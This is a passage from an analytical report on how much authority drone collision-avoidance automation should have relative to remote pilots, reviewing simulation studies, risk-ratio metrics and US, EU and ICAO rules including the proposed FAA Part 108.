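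When a late command arrives, the software checks whether it is still safe, and if it is, the aircraft follows it. Otherwise, the software "blends" the command with its own options by looking for a safe maneuver in the same direction. For example, if the pilot ordered a gentle right turn that is no longer enough, the software first looks for a safe right turn, probably a sharper one. If it finds none, it tries a left turn, which at least keeps the maneuver horizontal, and then any safe maneuver, including a climb or descent.

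Tabassum and Bai simulated 10,000 encounters with and without this method. The table compares the runs in which the delay varied around five seconds.

| | Without waiting | With the wait map |
|---|---|---|
| Onboard system took control because no pilot command had arrived | 87,153 | 10,278 |
| Pilot commands received | 793,529 | 921,993 |
| Onboard system overrode an available pilot command | 7,564 | 0 |
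| Unsafe late commands blended | 0 | 68,019 |

(With around 80 pilot commands per encounter, these figures evidently count repeated updates, not separate decisions.)

Waiting reduced takeovers for lack of a command by 88% and increased the number of commands received by 16%. In the runs that used blending, 84% of the blended maneuvers kept the pilot's direction, and the rest stayed in the same plane, horizontal or vertical. A fixed five-second wait did about as well as the map when the delay was always five seconds, but the map can be used without knowing the delay in advance.

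The safety results are harder to interpret. No near mid-air collisions occurred with or without the method, so the simulations cannot show that waiting prevents any. The method produced the fewest encounters with a loss of well clear, but the reported probability of being in that condition rose by about 19%, apparently because the aircraft spent more time in it. Tabassum and Bai present this probability as a rate per flight hour and classify it as "remote". It is not a real hourly rate, because they divide the probability by the total hours simulated, so running twice as many encounters would halve it. The losses were mild, with the worst scoring 3.79 on a scale where anything above 10 is significant.

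The experiment also provides little evidence about human judgment, because the pilot was a computer model that used avoidance software to choose its maneuvers, and each encounter involved only one other aircraft. The method does give the pilot more influence, but that is useful only if real pilots choose better maneuvers than the onboard system.

Still, it offers an alternative to a fixed cap. The aircraft could defer to the pilot until time runs short, then act by itself. The simulations covered slow links, not lost ones, but the same rule would work for both, because an aircraft that received no command would maneuver once the permitted wait ran out.

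### One pilot with several aircraft

The FAA's 2013 roadmap assumed that no pilot would control more than one unmanned aircraft at a time. Companies that want large fleets hope to change that with an arrangement researchers call "m:N", in which m people are in charge of N aircraft. The danger for detect and avoid is that two aircraft will need the same pilot at once.

*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, describes a NASA simulation in which 15 military drone pilots flew one, three and five Reapers at a time while carrying out surveillance tasks. Each 40-minute run included six traffic conflicts. The traffic display showed full alerts and guidance for only one aircraft at a time, so the pilots often had to switch to another aircraft before they could respond.

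| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response to a yellow corrective alert | 15.7 seconds | 19.9 seconds | 19.2 seconds |
| Average response to a red warning | 8.6 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Conflicts that ended in a loss of well clear | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
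| Extra time spent circling after a task was complete | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |

The pilots kept their aircraft apart well, and handling several aircraft mostly hurt their other work. When only one aircraft had a conflict, the number of aircraft made no significant difference to response times. But when two had conflicts at once, the pilots took about 17 seconds to deal with the aircraft on their display and nearly 30 to deal with the other. Some did not notice the second conflict until its alert became a red warning. These alerts came early enough to allow for a slow response, but a pilot who took 30 seconds to deal with the second aircraft would be too late if a collision were only 25 seconds away.

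Only one of the three losses of well clear came from a slow response. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic and then returned to course too soon. Pilots with several aircraft also tended to leave one off course while they attended to another, partly because no sound signaled the end of the conflict. Monk and colleagues suggest an automatic return to course, although the software would need to find a path free of traffic and allow for coordination with the controller.

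The pilots said three aircraft was about the most they could comfortably manage alone. Around 70% would accept automatic avoidance for threats requiring immediate action.

Pilots appear able to supervise many more aircraft at once when the aircraft are delivery drones. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) studied pilots who supervised simulated drones for Wing, a delivery company that took part in the research. Each pilot had about 25 to 30 drones in the air in one session and 80 to 100 in another. Both sessions included encounters with crewed aircraft and a change to bad weather. Overall workload generally stayed in the normal range and did not differ significantly between the sessions.

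Adams and colleagues overstate their results when they say they "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft make pilots perform worse. Only six pilots flew the larger fleet, so the study could easily have missed a real difference, and they always flew it after practicing with the smaller one. Most importantly, Wing's drones handle unexpected events without human help. The pilots monitored the airspace and could pause operations, but unlike NASA's pilots, they did not steer each drone around traffic. The study suggests that one person can supervise many aircraft when automation handles most tasks, which is a reason not to cap that automation.

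Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports that Julie Adams also found, in results she presented in July 2025, that pilots had their lowest workload when two crewed aircraft appeared in the same period, but were also less aware of the situation. A pilot with a low workload may therefore not be ready to intervene. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA Ames meeting to shape framework for routine autonomous multi-aircraft operations* describes the aim of the NASA-sponsored working group as finding the smallest number of people who can oversee a fleet without having too much or too little to do.

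In the same talk, Adams said that communication requirements, not the number of aircraft, drove the changes in workload and performance. In 2026, Commercial UAV News listed this among the notable findings presented to the group, by then renamed the Routine Autonomous Multi-Aircraft Operations Working Group. But the finding comes from one researcher's talk, and Aptima's summary gives no figures for it. The published experiment with Wing cannot confirm it, because the pilots did not have to talk to staff at the launch sites and the researchers did not vary the amount of communication.

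In the working group's white paper *Considerations for Airspace Integration Enabling Early Multi-Aircraft (m:N) Operations*, Lacher treats the need to talk to controllers by voice as a particular barrier to flying several aircraft. This is plausible because, although software can track traffic around five aircraft at once, a pilot can hold only one conversation at a time. A satellite delay makes this harder, because somebody else may start talking before the pilot's transmission goes out.

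A cap that required the pilot to approve every avoidance maneuver would add to these demands, and could limit fleet size more than any direct rule on it. If two aircraft needed approval within the same few seconds, one might have to wait until it was too late to maneuver.

Handing one of the aircraft to a second pilot would not solve this. NASA's Langley Research Center plans to transfer an aircraft in trouble to another pilot, so that one person can concentrate on it. That could work well for a failing battery, but the second pilot would need time to understand the situation, and Hobbs notes that some handovers leave several seconds in which neither pilot can send the aircraft a command.

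## Testing whether automation avoids collisions better than pilots

Keeping the remote pilot in charge of every avoidance maneuver makes flying safer only if pilots choose better than the software, and by enough to make up for the time they take. Researchers usually start with the pilot of a light aircraft looking out of the window, rather than the remote pilot, because detect and avoid has to replace that visual lookout.

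### How often pilots see other aircraft

Researchers at Mississippi State University tested 78 pilots in flight for ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024, updated October 2025), a study for the FAA. Most were students at a university flight school. The median pilot had two years' experience, and the pilots averaged 183 hours in simple single-engine aircraft. Each flew a set route, usually in a Cessna 172, and called out any traffic. The pilots wore eye-tracking glasses and did not learn the purpose of the flight until afterward. A second aircraft, usually 500 feet below them, repeatedly crossed their path, met them head-on or let them overtake it. A safety pilot with a traffic display made sure the two aircraft stayed apart.

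| Other aircraft | Encounters | Pilot saw it | Average distance when seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light aircraft, overtaken | 60 | 55 (92%) | 1.35 nautical miles |
| Helicopter, overtaken | 33 | 15 (45%) | 0.77 nautical miles |
| Helicopter, head-on | 24 | 6 (25%) | 0.45 nautical miles |
| Helicopter, crossing from the left | 11 | 8 (73%) | 0.73 nautical miles |
| Helicopter, crossing from the right | 11 | 4 (36%) | 1.02 nautical miles |
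| Drone with an 18-foot wingspan, overtaken | 50 | 22 (44%) | 0.34 nautical miles |

The pilots saw the other aircraft in 110 of the 189 encounters, or 58%. (ASSURE gives an overall figure of 43%, but that matches only the helicopter and drone encounters.)

A sighting helps only if it leaves time to act. The overtaken light aircraft was nearly two minutes away when the average pilot saw it, because the closing speed was only about 43 knots. Pilots never saw the helicopter in three-quarters of the head-on encounters, and when they did see it, it was about 15 seconds away.

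Some of the conditions made the pilots' task easier. They flew in daylight over quiet farmland, mostly in good weather, and the same helicopter returned repeatedly, so some began to predict where it would be. About half said they paid more attention to traffic than usual, although they were no more likely to see it. The 92% figure comes only from overtaking, which gives a pilot the most time to see the other aircraft. Other conditions made the task harder. The pilots were inexperienced, and the eye tracking suggested that such pilots search a narrower part of the view. The safety pilot in the right seat also blocked part of their view.

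The visual acquisition model extends these results to encounters that nobody has flown. It adds up the sighting rate over the whole time that the other aircraft is in view:

P(seen) = 1 − exp(−β · Q), where Q = ∫ (A / r²) · exp(−2.996 r / R) dt

Q measures the opportunity to see the other aircraft, and β measures how well the pilot uses it. ASSURE fitted β to 431 encounters with light aircraft and helicopters from this study and an earlier one, and got 2,859, plus or minus 486. Andrews's flight tests had given a β of 17,000 for pilots with no warning of traffic.

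Suppose two Cessna 172s approach head-on in clear air at a closing speed of 200 knots. With β at 17,000, each pilot has a 75% chance of seeing the other at least 12 seconds before they meet. With β at 2,859, that chance falls to 21%, and the chance that at least one of them has seen the other by then is 37%.

The new value is still rough. The separate sets of encounters, which differed in pilots, aircraft and geometry, gave values from 1,831 to 4,081. The fit also leaves out sightings closer than 0.3 nautical miles, where the formula may not hold. Half the drone sightings were that close, so the model is least reliable for drones, which are the hardest aircraft to see.

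### What a risk ratio counts

Seeing the other aircraft is only the first step, so researchers compare pilots and machines by the risk ratio, which counts how the encounters end. The near mid-air collisions that still happen with the system are of two kinds:

risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / near mid-air collisions without the system

"Unresolved" ones would have happened anyway, and the system failed to prevent them. "Induced" ones happen only because the system maneuvered.

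Suppose 100 of 1,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without a collision avoidance system. With system A, 14 of those 100 still do, and so do 6 of the 900 that would have been safe. Its risk ratio is (14 + 6) / 100 = 0.20, of which 0.14 is unresolved and 0.06 induced. System B leaves 8 collisions unresolved and induces 12, so its risk ratio is also 0.20.

The two systems look equal only because a tenth of the encounters in this set are dangerous. If 10 in 1,000 encounters in real traffic were dangerous and each system failed at the same rates as before, System A would leave 1.4 near mid-air collisions unresolved and induce 6.6, for a risk ratio of 0.80. System B would leave 0.8 and induce 13.2, for a ratio of 1.40, which is worse than having no system. Real systems would do better, because most harmless traffic passes too far away for a small maneuver to matter. A risk ratio therefore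 means little without a description of the encounters used to calculate it. Underhill and colleagues simulated extra close encounters, which are rare, and then weighted the results to correct for the excess.

The split also matters for a cap on automation because a pilot's veto can prevent an induced collision but not one that the automatic maneuver failed to avoid. To prevent the latter, the pilot would need a better maneuver and enough time to fly it.

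### How pilots compare with the limits for small drones

ASTM's standard for small unmanned aircraft uses the same kind of ratio to set separate limits for near mid-air collisions and for losing well clear. The limits are 0.30 and 0.50, respectively, if the other aircraft does not broadcast its position, and a stricter 0.18 and 0.40 if it does, because aircraft that broadcast are easier to detect.

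ASSURE simulated what pilots would achieve by the same measure. In each run the pilot saw the other aircraft at a moment that the visual acquisition model determined, waited for a fixed delay and turned. These are some of the risk ratios for near mid-air collisions between two Cessnas, with β at 2,859:

| Pilots' response after a sighting | One pilot avoids | Both pilots avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Standard turn after 12 seconds | 0.775 | 0.584 |
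| Standard turn after 3 seconds | 0.625 | 0.331 |
| Turn at three times the standard rate after 6 seconds | 0.619 | 0.297 |
| Turn at three times the standard rate after 3 seconds | 0.503 | 0.247 |

ASSURE concludes that these results support ASTM's limits of 0.30 and 0.50, on the principle that a drone should be at least as safe as two pilots who are both looking. But the results match those limits only with a triple-rate turn after six seconds, or with a standard turn after six seconds and a β of 4,081. In the study's standard case, two pilots achieve only 0.584. A drone that meets the 0.30 limit by itself would leave about half as many near mid-air collisions as the two pilots would.

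These figures are less precise than their three decimal places imply. ASSURE describes them as results from 10,000 encounters, but the Cessna ratios are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests they come from a smaller set of 100. Only 32 of those would have been near mid-air collisions, and the researchers ran each encounter ten times, which would explain the 320.

Underhill and colleagues got far better results for pilots, with ratios from 0.004 to 0.24 when both aircraft could avoid. They used values of β from 4,250 to 17,000, and their simulated pilots started to maneuver 10 seconds after a sighting. DAIDALUS, a program that calculates how to remain well clear, guided the maneuvers using the other aircraft's exact position and speed, which no human can judge as well by eye. Underhill and colleagues accepted assumptions that favored pilots because any limit based on the results would then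 be strict.

Estimates of how well two pilots avoid a collision therefore range from 0.004 to 0.584, a factor of nearly 150. I give more weight to the upper end, because the lower β comes from recent flights and the assumptions that flatter pilots all lower the estimates. If the upper end is closer to the truth, the ASTM limits already require more of a small drone than pilots achieve by eye.

A near mid-air collision with a small drone is also less likely to end in contact. Underhill and colleagues use an estimate that 2.5% of near mid-air collisions between two crewed aircraft end in contact, compared with 0.06% to 0.1% when one aircraft is a small drone. Multiplying these figures by the risk ratio gives the chance of contact in an encounter that would otherwise have been a near mid-air collision. That chance is at most 0.03% for a drone at the 0.30 limit and about 1.5% for two pilots at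 0.584. The lower risk per encounter is reassuring, but the total risk also depends on the number of encounters, and fleets of delivery drones would add a great many.

None of this measures a remote pilot, who relies on the drone's sensors and can't look out of a window. To judge a cap, a regulator would need to compare two versions of the same aircraft with the same sensors, one that waits for the pilot and one that does not. The table hints at how much waiting matters. When only one pilot takes avoiding action, reducing the delay from 12 seconds to 3 lowers the ratio from 0.775 to 0.625, with the same eyesight and the same turn. A remote pilot's judgment would have to outweigh a loss of that kind to make waiting worthwhile.

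### Where simulated encounters come from

Near mid-air collisions are too rare to observe in large numbers and too dangerous to stage, so most of the evidence comes from simulation. According to Katz and colleagues, researchers built the encounter models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. They identified encounters in the tracks, recorded variables such as altitude and speed, and fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how the variables depend on one another. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that chose altitude and speed independently would produce unrealistic combinations.

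One network generates the starting positions and speeds. A second generates the turns, climbs and changes of speed at each later moment, based on the moment before. If a controller is handling both aircraft, the model has to generate their paths together, because the controller's instructions link them. If two pilots are flying by eye, researchers can generate the paths separately and then place them so that they meet.

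The simulation then runs each encounter twice, with and without the avoidance system. This easily produces thousands of results, but only for the kinds of traffic in the data. When a new type of aircraft has little flight history, modelers must rely on expert opinion about how it will fly.

Reliance on simulated pilots weakens tests of automation as well as the estimates for human pilots. The estimate that TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of 62 comes from simulations in which both crews respond to their advisories, but EUROCONTROL's radar data show that crews often don't. A simulation can closely match how an automatic system responds in the air, but the other aircraft may still have a pilot, whose response is harder to simulate.

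Simulations can also miss the effects of sensor faults. They often include ordinary measurement errors, but Underhill and colleagues left system robustness and availability out of their study. If a system with a risk ratio of 0.20 fails to operate in 5% of encounters, its ratio rises only to 0.24. A fault that makes the system report a nonexistent aircraft can do more harm, because it can make a safe encounter dangerous.

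An attacker could also create such a false aircraft by broadcasting a position. According to Katz and colleagues, a collision avoidance system must confirm a broadcast position by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder before using it. Randomly generated encounters are a poor test of that defense, since an attacker would choose the worst moment. Requiring the pilot's approval would help only if the pilot had another source of information, such as the controller, because the pilot's display would show the same false aircraft.

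### Several aircraft and the return to course

Tests under detect-and-avoid standards end when the conflict is over, and most simulations involve only two aircraft. In *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023), Romani de Oliveira, Matsumoto and colleagues at Boeing's research division studied what happens afterward. They put four aircraft in an area about 20 kilometers across, gave each a destination and simulated 122,416 combinations of routes. After every avoidance maneuver, the aircraft had to find its own way back.

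Researchers tested DAIDALUS and ACAS sXu, each with and without an added order of priority. With the order, an aircraft ignored any aircraft ranked below it, so only one of each pair had to give way.

| Software | Extra fuel | Two aircraft came within 2,000 feet | An aircraft had not arrived after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIDALUS | 9.7% | 0.0065% of combinations | 1.6% |
| DAIDALUS with added priorities | 4.8% | 0.0041% | None |
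| ACAS sXu | 20.7% | 4.1% | 0.16% |
| ACAS sXu with added priorities | 10.9% | 20% | 0.0018% |

The last column shows a failure that a risk ratio does not measure. Each aircraft decided independently when to turn back, and some turned into a new conflict, avoided it, turned back again and met another. In about 2,000 combinations with plain DAIDALUS, this kept at least one aircraft from arriving. A real aircraft in that position might run low on fuel or battery and have to make an emergency landing.

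ACAS sXu would have passed the standard's test for losing well clear, which limits the ratio of losses with the system to losses without avoidance to 0.40. Without avoidance, aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in 78.5% of the combinations. The system's ratio was 0.05, or 0.25 with the added priorities, although with those priorities a fifth of the combinations still had a loss of well clear.

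These results do not show that DAIDALUS is the better system. The aircraft in these runs could only turn, although ACAS sXu can also order climbs and descents. DAIDALUS was also meant to keep them 4,000 feet apart, twice the target distance for ACAS sXu. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues call the comparison "notional". When they let the aircraft using DAIDALUS climb as well as turn, none came within 2,000 feet of another.

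Assigning priorities to the aircraft stopped the endless maneuvering with DAIDALUS, but made close approaches five times as common with ACAS sXu, perhaps because the priorities conflicted with that system's own rules for handling several aircraft. A remote pilot or controller might solve the same coordination problem by telling one aircraft to wait. Since a simple priority rule solved it for one system but made the other less safe, designers have to test the rule and the avoidance system together.

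Shorter simulations would have missed much of this. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues also stopped their simulations at the end of the first avoidance maneuver to see whether the early results predicted the later ones. The early results predicted the wasted fuel well but explained only about 11% of the variation in how often aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

### When the maneuver causes the collision

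Small drones often detect traffic too late to consult anyone. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) studied Amazon's MK30, which detects other aircraft less than a kilometer away and under 20 seconds before the closest approach. They work for Amazon, which has an interest in the result, but they report the collisions their software causes as well as those it prevents.

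The drone makes a single planned maneuver. It moves up to 30 meters away from its route, continues forward at that distance, and begins to return 20 seconds after the maneuver started. The software chooses only which direction to move. One policy steers directly away from where the other aircraft is expected to be at the closest approach. This intuitive choice relies on a position that the drone estimates poorly, because its cameras measure the other aircraft's direction much better than its distance.

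The other policy allows for that error. Suppose a helicopter flies level across the drone's path. If the drone's estimate of the helicopter's distance is wrong, the helicopter may pass in front instead of behind, or on the left instead of the right, but it will still pass at about the predicted height. The dangerous positions lie in a roughly horizontal plane, so the drone should climb or descend out of it. More generally, the policy steers the drone at right angles to the plane that contains both aircraft's directions of flight.

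Callari and colleagues ran each of 10,000 encounters with and without a maneuver:

| | Away from the predicted position | Away from the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions without a maneuver | 980 | 980 |
| Collisions prevented | 947 | 955 |
| Collisions not prevented | 33 | 25 |
| Collisions caused | 48 | 9 |
| Risk ratio | 0.083 | 0.035 |

The intuitive policy caused more collisions than it failed to prevent. It did worst against ultralight aircraft, where it caused 17 of the 20 collisions that remained. The second policy did better mostly because it caused fewer collisions.

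These ratios are far lower than the ASTM limits, but the two aren't comparable because the limits apply to near mid-air collisions. For most aircraft, a "collision" here means coming within 7 meters horizontally and 3.5 meters vertically, whereas a near mid-air collision extends to 500 feet, or about 150 meters. A drone that moves only 30 meters could avoid nearly all collisions but few near mid-air collisions. Hot-air balloons also account for 566 of the 980 collisions, and both policies avoided all but one of those. Without the balloons, the ratios rise to 0.19 and 0.08.

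Which of the two policies does better depends on how much room the drone has. When Callari and colleagues allowed it only 15 meters vertically, the intuitive policy did better, at 0.088 against 0.127. The other policy usually chooses to climb or descend, so it lost half of its movement. An operator who changed the height limit without repeating the test could therefore be using the worse policy.

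By these counts, a human veto would have to be very accurate to reduce collisions, even if there were time for one. With the better policy, a perfect pilot could prevent nine collisions by stopping the maneuvers that caused them. But a pilot who also wrongly stopped 1% of the 955 maneuvers that prevented a collision would allow nine or ten others, which cancels the benefit.

### Components that learn from data

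The avoidance software in these studies follows formulas or tables that engineers can inspect. Some newer designs are harder to inspect because they use machine learning, such as the neural networks that compress the ACAS X cost tables. A neural network is a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, set during training so that its outputs match the table. The network takes up much less memory than the table but only approximates it, and may be badly wrong for some combination of positions and speeds that nobody has tried. Katz and colleagues also mention systems that learn to avoid collisions without such a table, and warn that these methods are often brittle.

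Simulation can find such errors but cannot rule them out, because it covers only a sample of cases. Formal verification mathematically proves a statement about every input in a given range. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues applied a program called Reluplex to 45 networks that imitated an early version of the ACAS Xu tables. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They also found a case in which another network broke a rule they had set for it.

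Proofs of this kind cover a single decision, but an aircraft can make a series of reasonable decisions and still collide. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran therefore analyzed whole encounters. They found some that ended in a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an immediate response and another aircraft that flew straight. Their result applies to those early networks, not to the tables the networks imitate, but it shows that a network can satisfy many sensible rules and still fail to prevent collisions.

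Aviation regulators have begun to set out what they expect of machine learning. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, and to show that the training data represent those conditions and that the component performs acceptably on new data. The guidance covers components that stop learning before approval, in systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight, but not more advanced automation. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety likewise separates components that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, because results from tests before approval may no longer apply to the second kind a year later.

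The conditions to define for collision avoidance include the number of other aircraft. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues had hoped to speed up their four-aircraft simulations with neural networks that imitate ACAS X, but could not because every suitable network they found could handle only one intruder.

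## Maximum levels, minimum levels and performance targets in rules and standards

Tests show an avoidance system's performance only in encounters that testers thought to simulate or fly. A regulator who doubts the tests could limit automation directly, and several official texts appear to do so. Most of these texts limit the machine's authority, meaning its power to act against the pilot's wishes, but not its autonomy. The newest US proposal would instead require a good deal of automation.

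### Texts that read like a cap

The FAA's 2013 roadmap left room for automatic collision avoidance, although it assumed no "fully autonomous" operations and so looks like the clearest case of a maximum level. A note in the roadmap defines an autonomous operation as one whose design prevents any person from affecting the aircraft's normal operation. By that definition, an aircraft that starts a climb by itself 25 seconds before a collision is not autonomous if the pilot can stop the climb. The assumption was also a planning tool, not a law. At the time, the FAA approved unmanned flights case by case, and an FAA notice said that each application "must be evaluated on its own technical merits".

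The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made a similar distinction in Circular 328, published in 2011, which covered aircraft that a remote pilot can manage in real time but not fully autonomous ones. ICAO defines an autonomous aircraft as one that "does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". The circular limited the scope of ICAO's rulemaking but did not prohibit autonomous aircraft. Article 8 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on which ICAO's rules are based, allows a country to give special authorization for a pilotless aircraft to fly over its territory.

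Section 107.19 of Part 107, the binding US rule for drones under 55 pounds, requires the remote pilot to have "the ability to direct the small unmanned aircraft" so that the flight complies with the rules. FAA guidance accepts commands such as "climb", "land now" or "return home", so the pilot need not be able to steer by hand. According to a National Academies publication, a small drone needs a control link even when its entire flight is preprogrammed. The FAA discussed automation in the rule's preamble (Federal Register, 2016) under the heading "Mitigating Loss of Positive Control Risk". The duty to direct the aircraft does not prohibit a drone from avoiding traffic automatically.

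Part 107 contains one hard limit related to automation. Section 107.35 forbids a person to fly more than one drone at a time, however capable the drones are. The FAA can relax this limit for particular operators, and it plans to allow much larger fleets. In the Federal Register (2022), the FAA set out criteria for approving the Wingcopter 198, a 53-pound delivery drone that would rely on "high levels of automation", with up to 20 aircraft for each pilot. The criteria still require that the pilot be able to reroute the drone and end its flight safely.

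The European Union comes closer to setting a cap. Its drone regulation, 2019/947, defines an autonomous operation as one that takes place "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". The EU's aviation safety agency says that such operations are not allowed in the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights of drones under 25 kilograms within the pilot's sight. A drone that follows a programmed route is "automatic" if the pilot can step in, and the agency's guidance does not count a lost link as autonomous operation. Autonomous flight is possible in the "specific" category, where an authority normally assesses the operation first, but the operator must show who or what performs each of the remote pilot's tasks.

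The agency explains the difference by saying that autonomous flight needs more technical checking than the open category provides. Nobody examines an open-category flight beforehand, so the rules ban autonomous flight in that category instead of checking it.

EU Regulation 2019/945 caps automation itself for one class of open-category drone. Drones in class C4, meant largely for model aircraft, must "not be capable of automatic control modes". The exceptions are stabilization that does not directly affect the flight path and a function that moves the controls to a preset position if the link fails. An automatic avoidance turn fits neither. In return, most of the equipment requirements for other classes do not apply to C4 drones.

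| Text | What it requires or excludes | Automatic avoidance maneuver that the pilot can stop |
|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, 2013 | The pilot has full control or can override | Allowed |
| ICAO Circular 328, 2011 | Sets aside aircraft that a pilot cannot manage in real time | Allowed |
| Part 107 | The pilot can direct the drone | Allowed |
| EU open category in general | The pilot can intervene | Allowed |
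| EU class C4 | No automatic control modes, with two exceptions | Forbidden |

These rules also differ in what they require of an override. The ability to order a drone home satisfies Part 107, although the order may arrive too late to affect a ten-second maneuver. None of the texts in the table specifies how quickly an intervention must take effect, so a pilot could have the required control over the flight as a whole but almost none during its most dangerous half minute.

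### A minimum level in the proposed Part 108

In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight. It would cover flights up to 400 feet above the ground by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, according to *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025). The official summary of the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) describes the regulations as "performance-based", but at least one part of the proposal works as a minimum level of automation.

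That part is section 108.810, on "simplified user interaction". The Chinese drone maker DJI objected that the section would accept only highly automated drones, although pilots fly most of today's drones manually with a remote controller. DJI makes many of those drones, so it has an interest in keeping them legal. The FAA must give a reasoned response to significant objections, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) expected it to change the proposal to address some of them, but probably not all.

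The FAA justified the change by pointing to what the industry already does. The agency wrote that "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease", in a passage quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025). The proposal replaces the remote pilot with other roles. An operations supervisor is the "final authority" for the safety of all the operator's drones, according to Pilot Institute, a training company. The phrase comes from the rule on crewed flight, where it describes a pilot's power over one aircraft. A flight coordinator oversees individual flights but has only limited control of the drones. An operator may not assign a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions, according to Autonomy Global (2025). This workload test would replace Part 107's fixed limit of one drone.

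A rule already in force for crewed aircraft shows what a minimum of this kind can look like. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special requirements for light-sport category aircraft with simplified flight controls* lets a manufacturer give a light aircraft that designation on three conditions:

- The flight path and power are automated, and the pilot can intervene only without primary flight controls.
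- The design inherently prevents loss of control in likely circumstances, whatever the pilot does.
- The pilot can "quickly and safely discontinue or alter the flight", and cannot trigger this by accident.

The designation is voluntary, but its conditions show that a high minimum level of automation can coexist with an override. The designer removes manual control but leaves the pilot a way to change or end the flight.

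They also do not specify who decides to avoid another aircraft. In its framework on aircraft automation, the FAA separates control automation, such as an autopilot, from information automation, which calculates and presents data, and expects their approval criteria to differ. Section 22.180, the light-sport rule, covers control automation. An aircraft could meet its conditions and still rely on the pilot to select "descend" when traffic appears. A regulator who wants automatic avoidance therefore has to require it separately from any minimum level of automation for steering.

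Opponents of the Part 108 minimum want to keep a person in direct command of simple flights. In an opinion piece, DroneXL (2025) asked the FAA to supplement Part 108 with a category for low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot, who would fly manually or use a simple preprogrammed route. Their case is reasonable for a slow inspection flight close to a building, where crewed aircraft rarely go and the main hazard is hitting the building. It is weaker for a drone several miles away that may have to avoid a helicopter when its control link has a delay of a few seconds.

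### Right of way as a rule for machines

Most of the public argument about Part 108 has concerned right of way instead of automation. Part 107 requires small drones to yield to every other aircraft. Under the proposal, as Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, summarizes it, a Part 108 drone would normally have priority over a crewed aircraft. It would have to yield if the crewed aircraft:

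- broadcasts its position by ADS-B Out, a standard transmitter, or by an approved "electronic conspicuity" device, which makes an aircraft detectable to others;
- is in class B or C airspace, around the busier airports;
- is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- is over the most densely populated areas, which the FAA calls Category 5.

These conditions suit software better than the traditional rules, which require judging whether a converging aircraft is a glider and which pilot has the other on the right. A computer can check for a broadcast and look up the airspace and the population below. Only the exception for takeoff and landing depends on what the other pilot intends.

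A drone that relies on broadcasts cannot detect an aircraft that makes none. Over farmland, the proposal solves this by giving the drone priority over such aircraft. Near a heliport, however, the drone must yield to a landing helicopter whether or not the helicopter broadcasts, so the operator would need a radar, a camera or some other source of information about aircraft that do not broadcast.

Where the drone has priority, the crewed aircraft's pilot must avoid the collision, and has to see the drone to do so. ASSURE's flight tests suggest that this is unreliable, since pilots overtaking a drone with an 18-foot wingspan missed it more than half the time. The Wingcopter 198 is smaller, with a wingspan of six and a half feet. The proposal would therefore require a level of automation in the drone while still relying on the other aircraft's pilot to see it.

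AOPA, the main US association of private pilots, reports in *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* that the FAA also considered requiring ADS-B Out for all operations below 500 feet. This would have made every aircraft there visible to the drones' software, but it would have put the burden on those who fly without a transmitter.

### The state of the proposal

The first comment period on the FAA's proposed Part 108 rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) closed on October 6, 2025. More than half of the comments addressed right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. Many commenters argued that rules that vary by area would cause confusion, and some objected to making crewed aircraft yield to unmanned ones at all.

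On January 28, 2026, the FAA reopened comments for two weeks, until February 11. It asked about right of way and about electronic conspicuity devices, including how they compare with ADS-B Out, how soon they could reach the market and how they would alert pilots. It did not ask about the level of automation, so the objections to section 108.810 rest on the comments from 2025. A report published after the reopening by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and unmanned aircraft, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

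The FAA sent its final rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on July 10, 2026. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the text was not yet public. The law requires the FAA to issue the rule within 16 months of the proposal, by December 7, 2026. As that date approached, AVweb reported that the review was still under way. The FAA may have changed the minimum level, the right-of-way scheme or both, so until it publishes the final text, the proposal is evidence of the agency's thinking rather than of the law.

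### Performance targets in SORA

A performance target lets the operator decide how to divide the work between pilot and automation. The most widely used method of setting one for drones is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which JARUS publishes and the EU accepts for its specific category. Version 2.5 dates from 2024. SORA assesses the risk to people on the ground separately from the risk to other aircraft.

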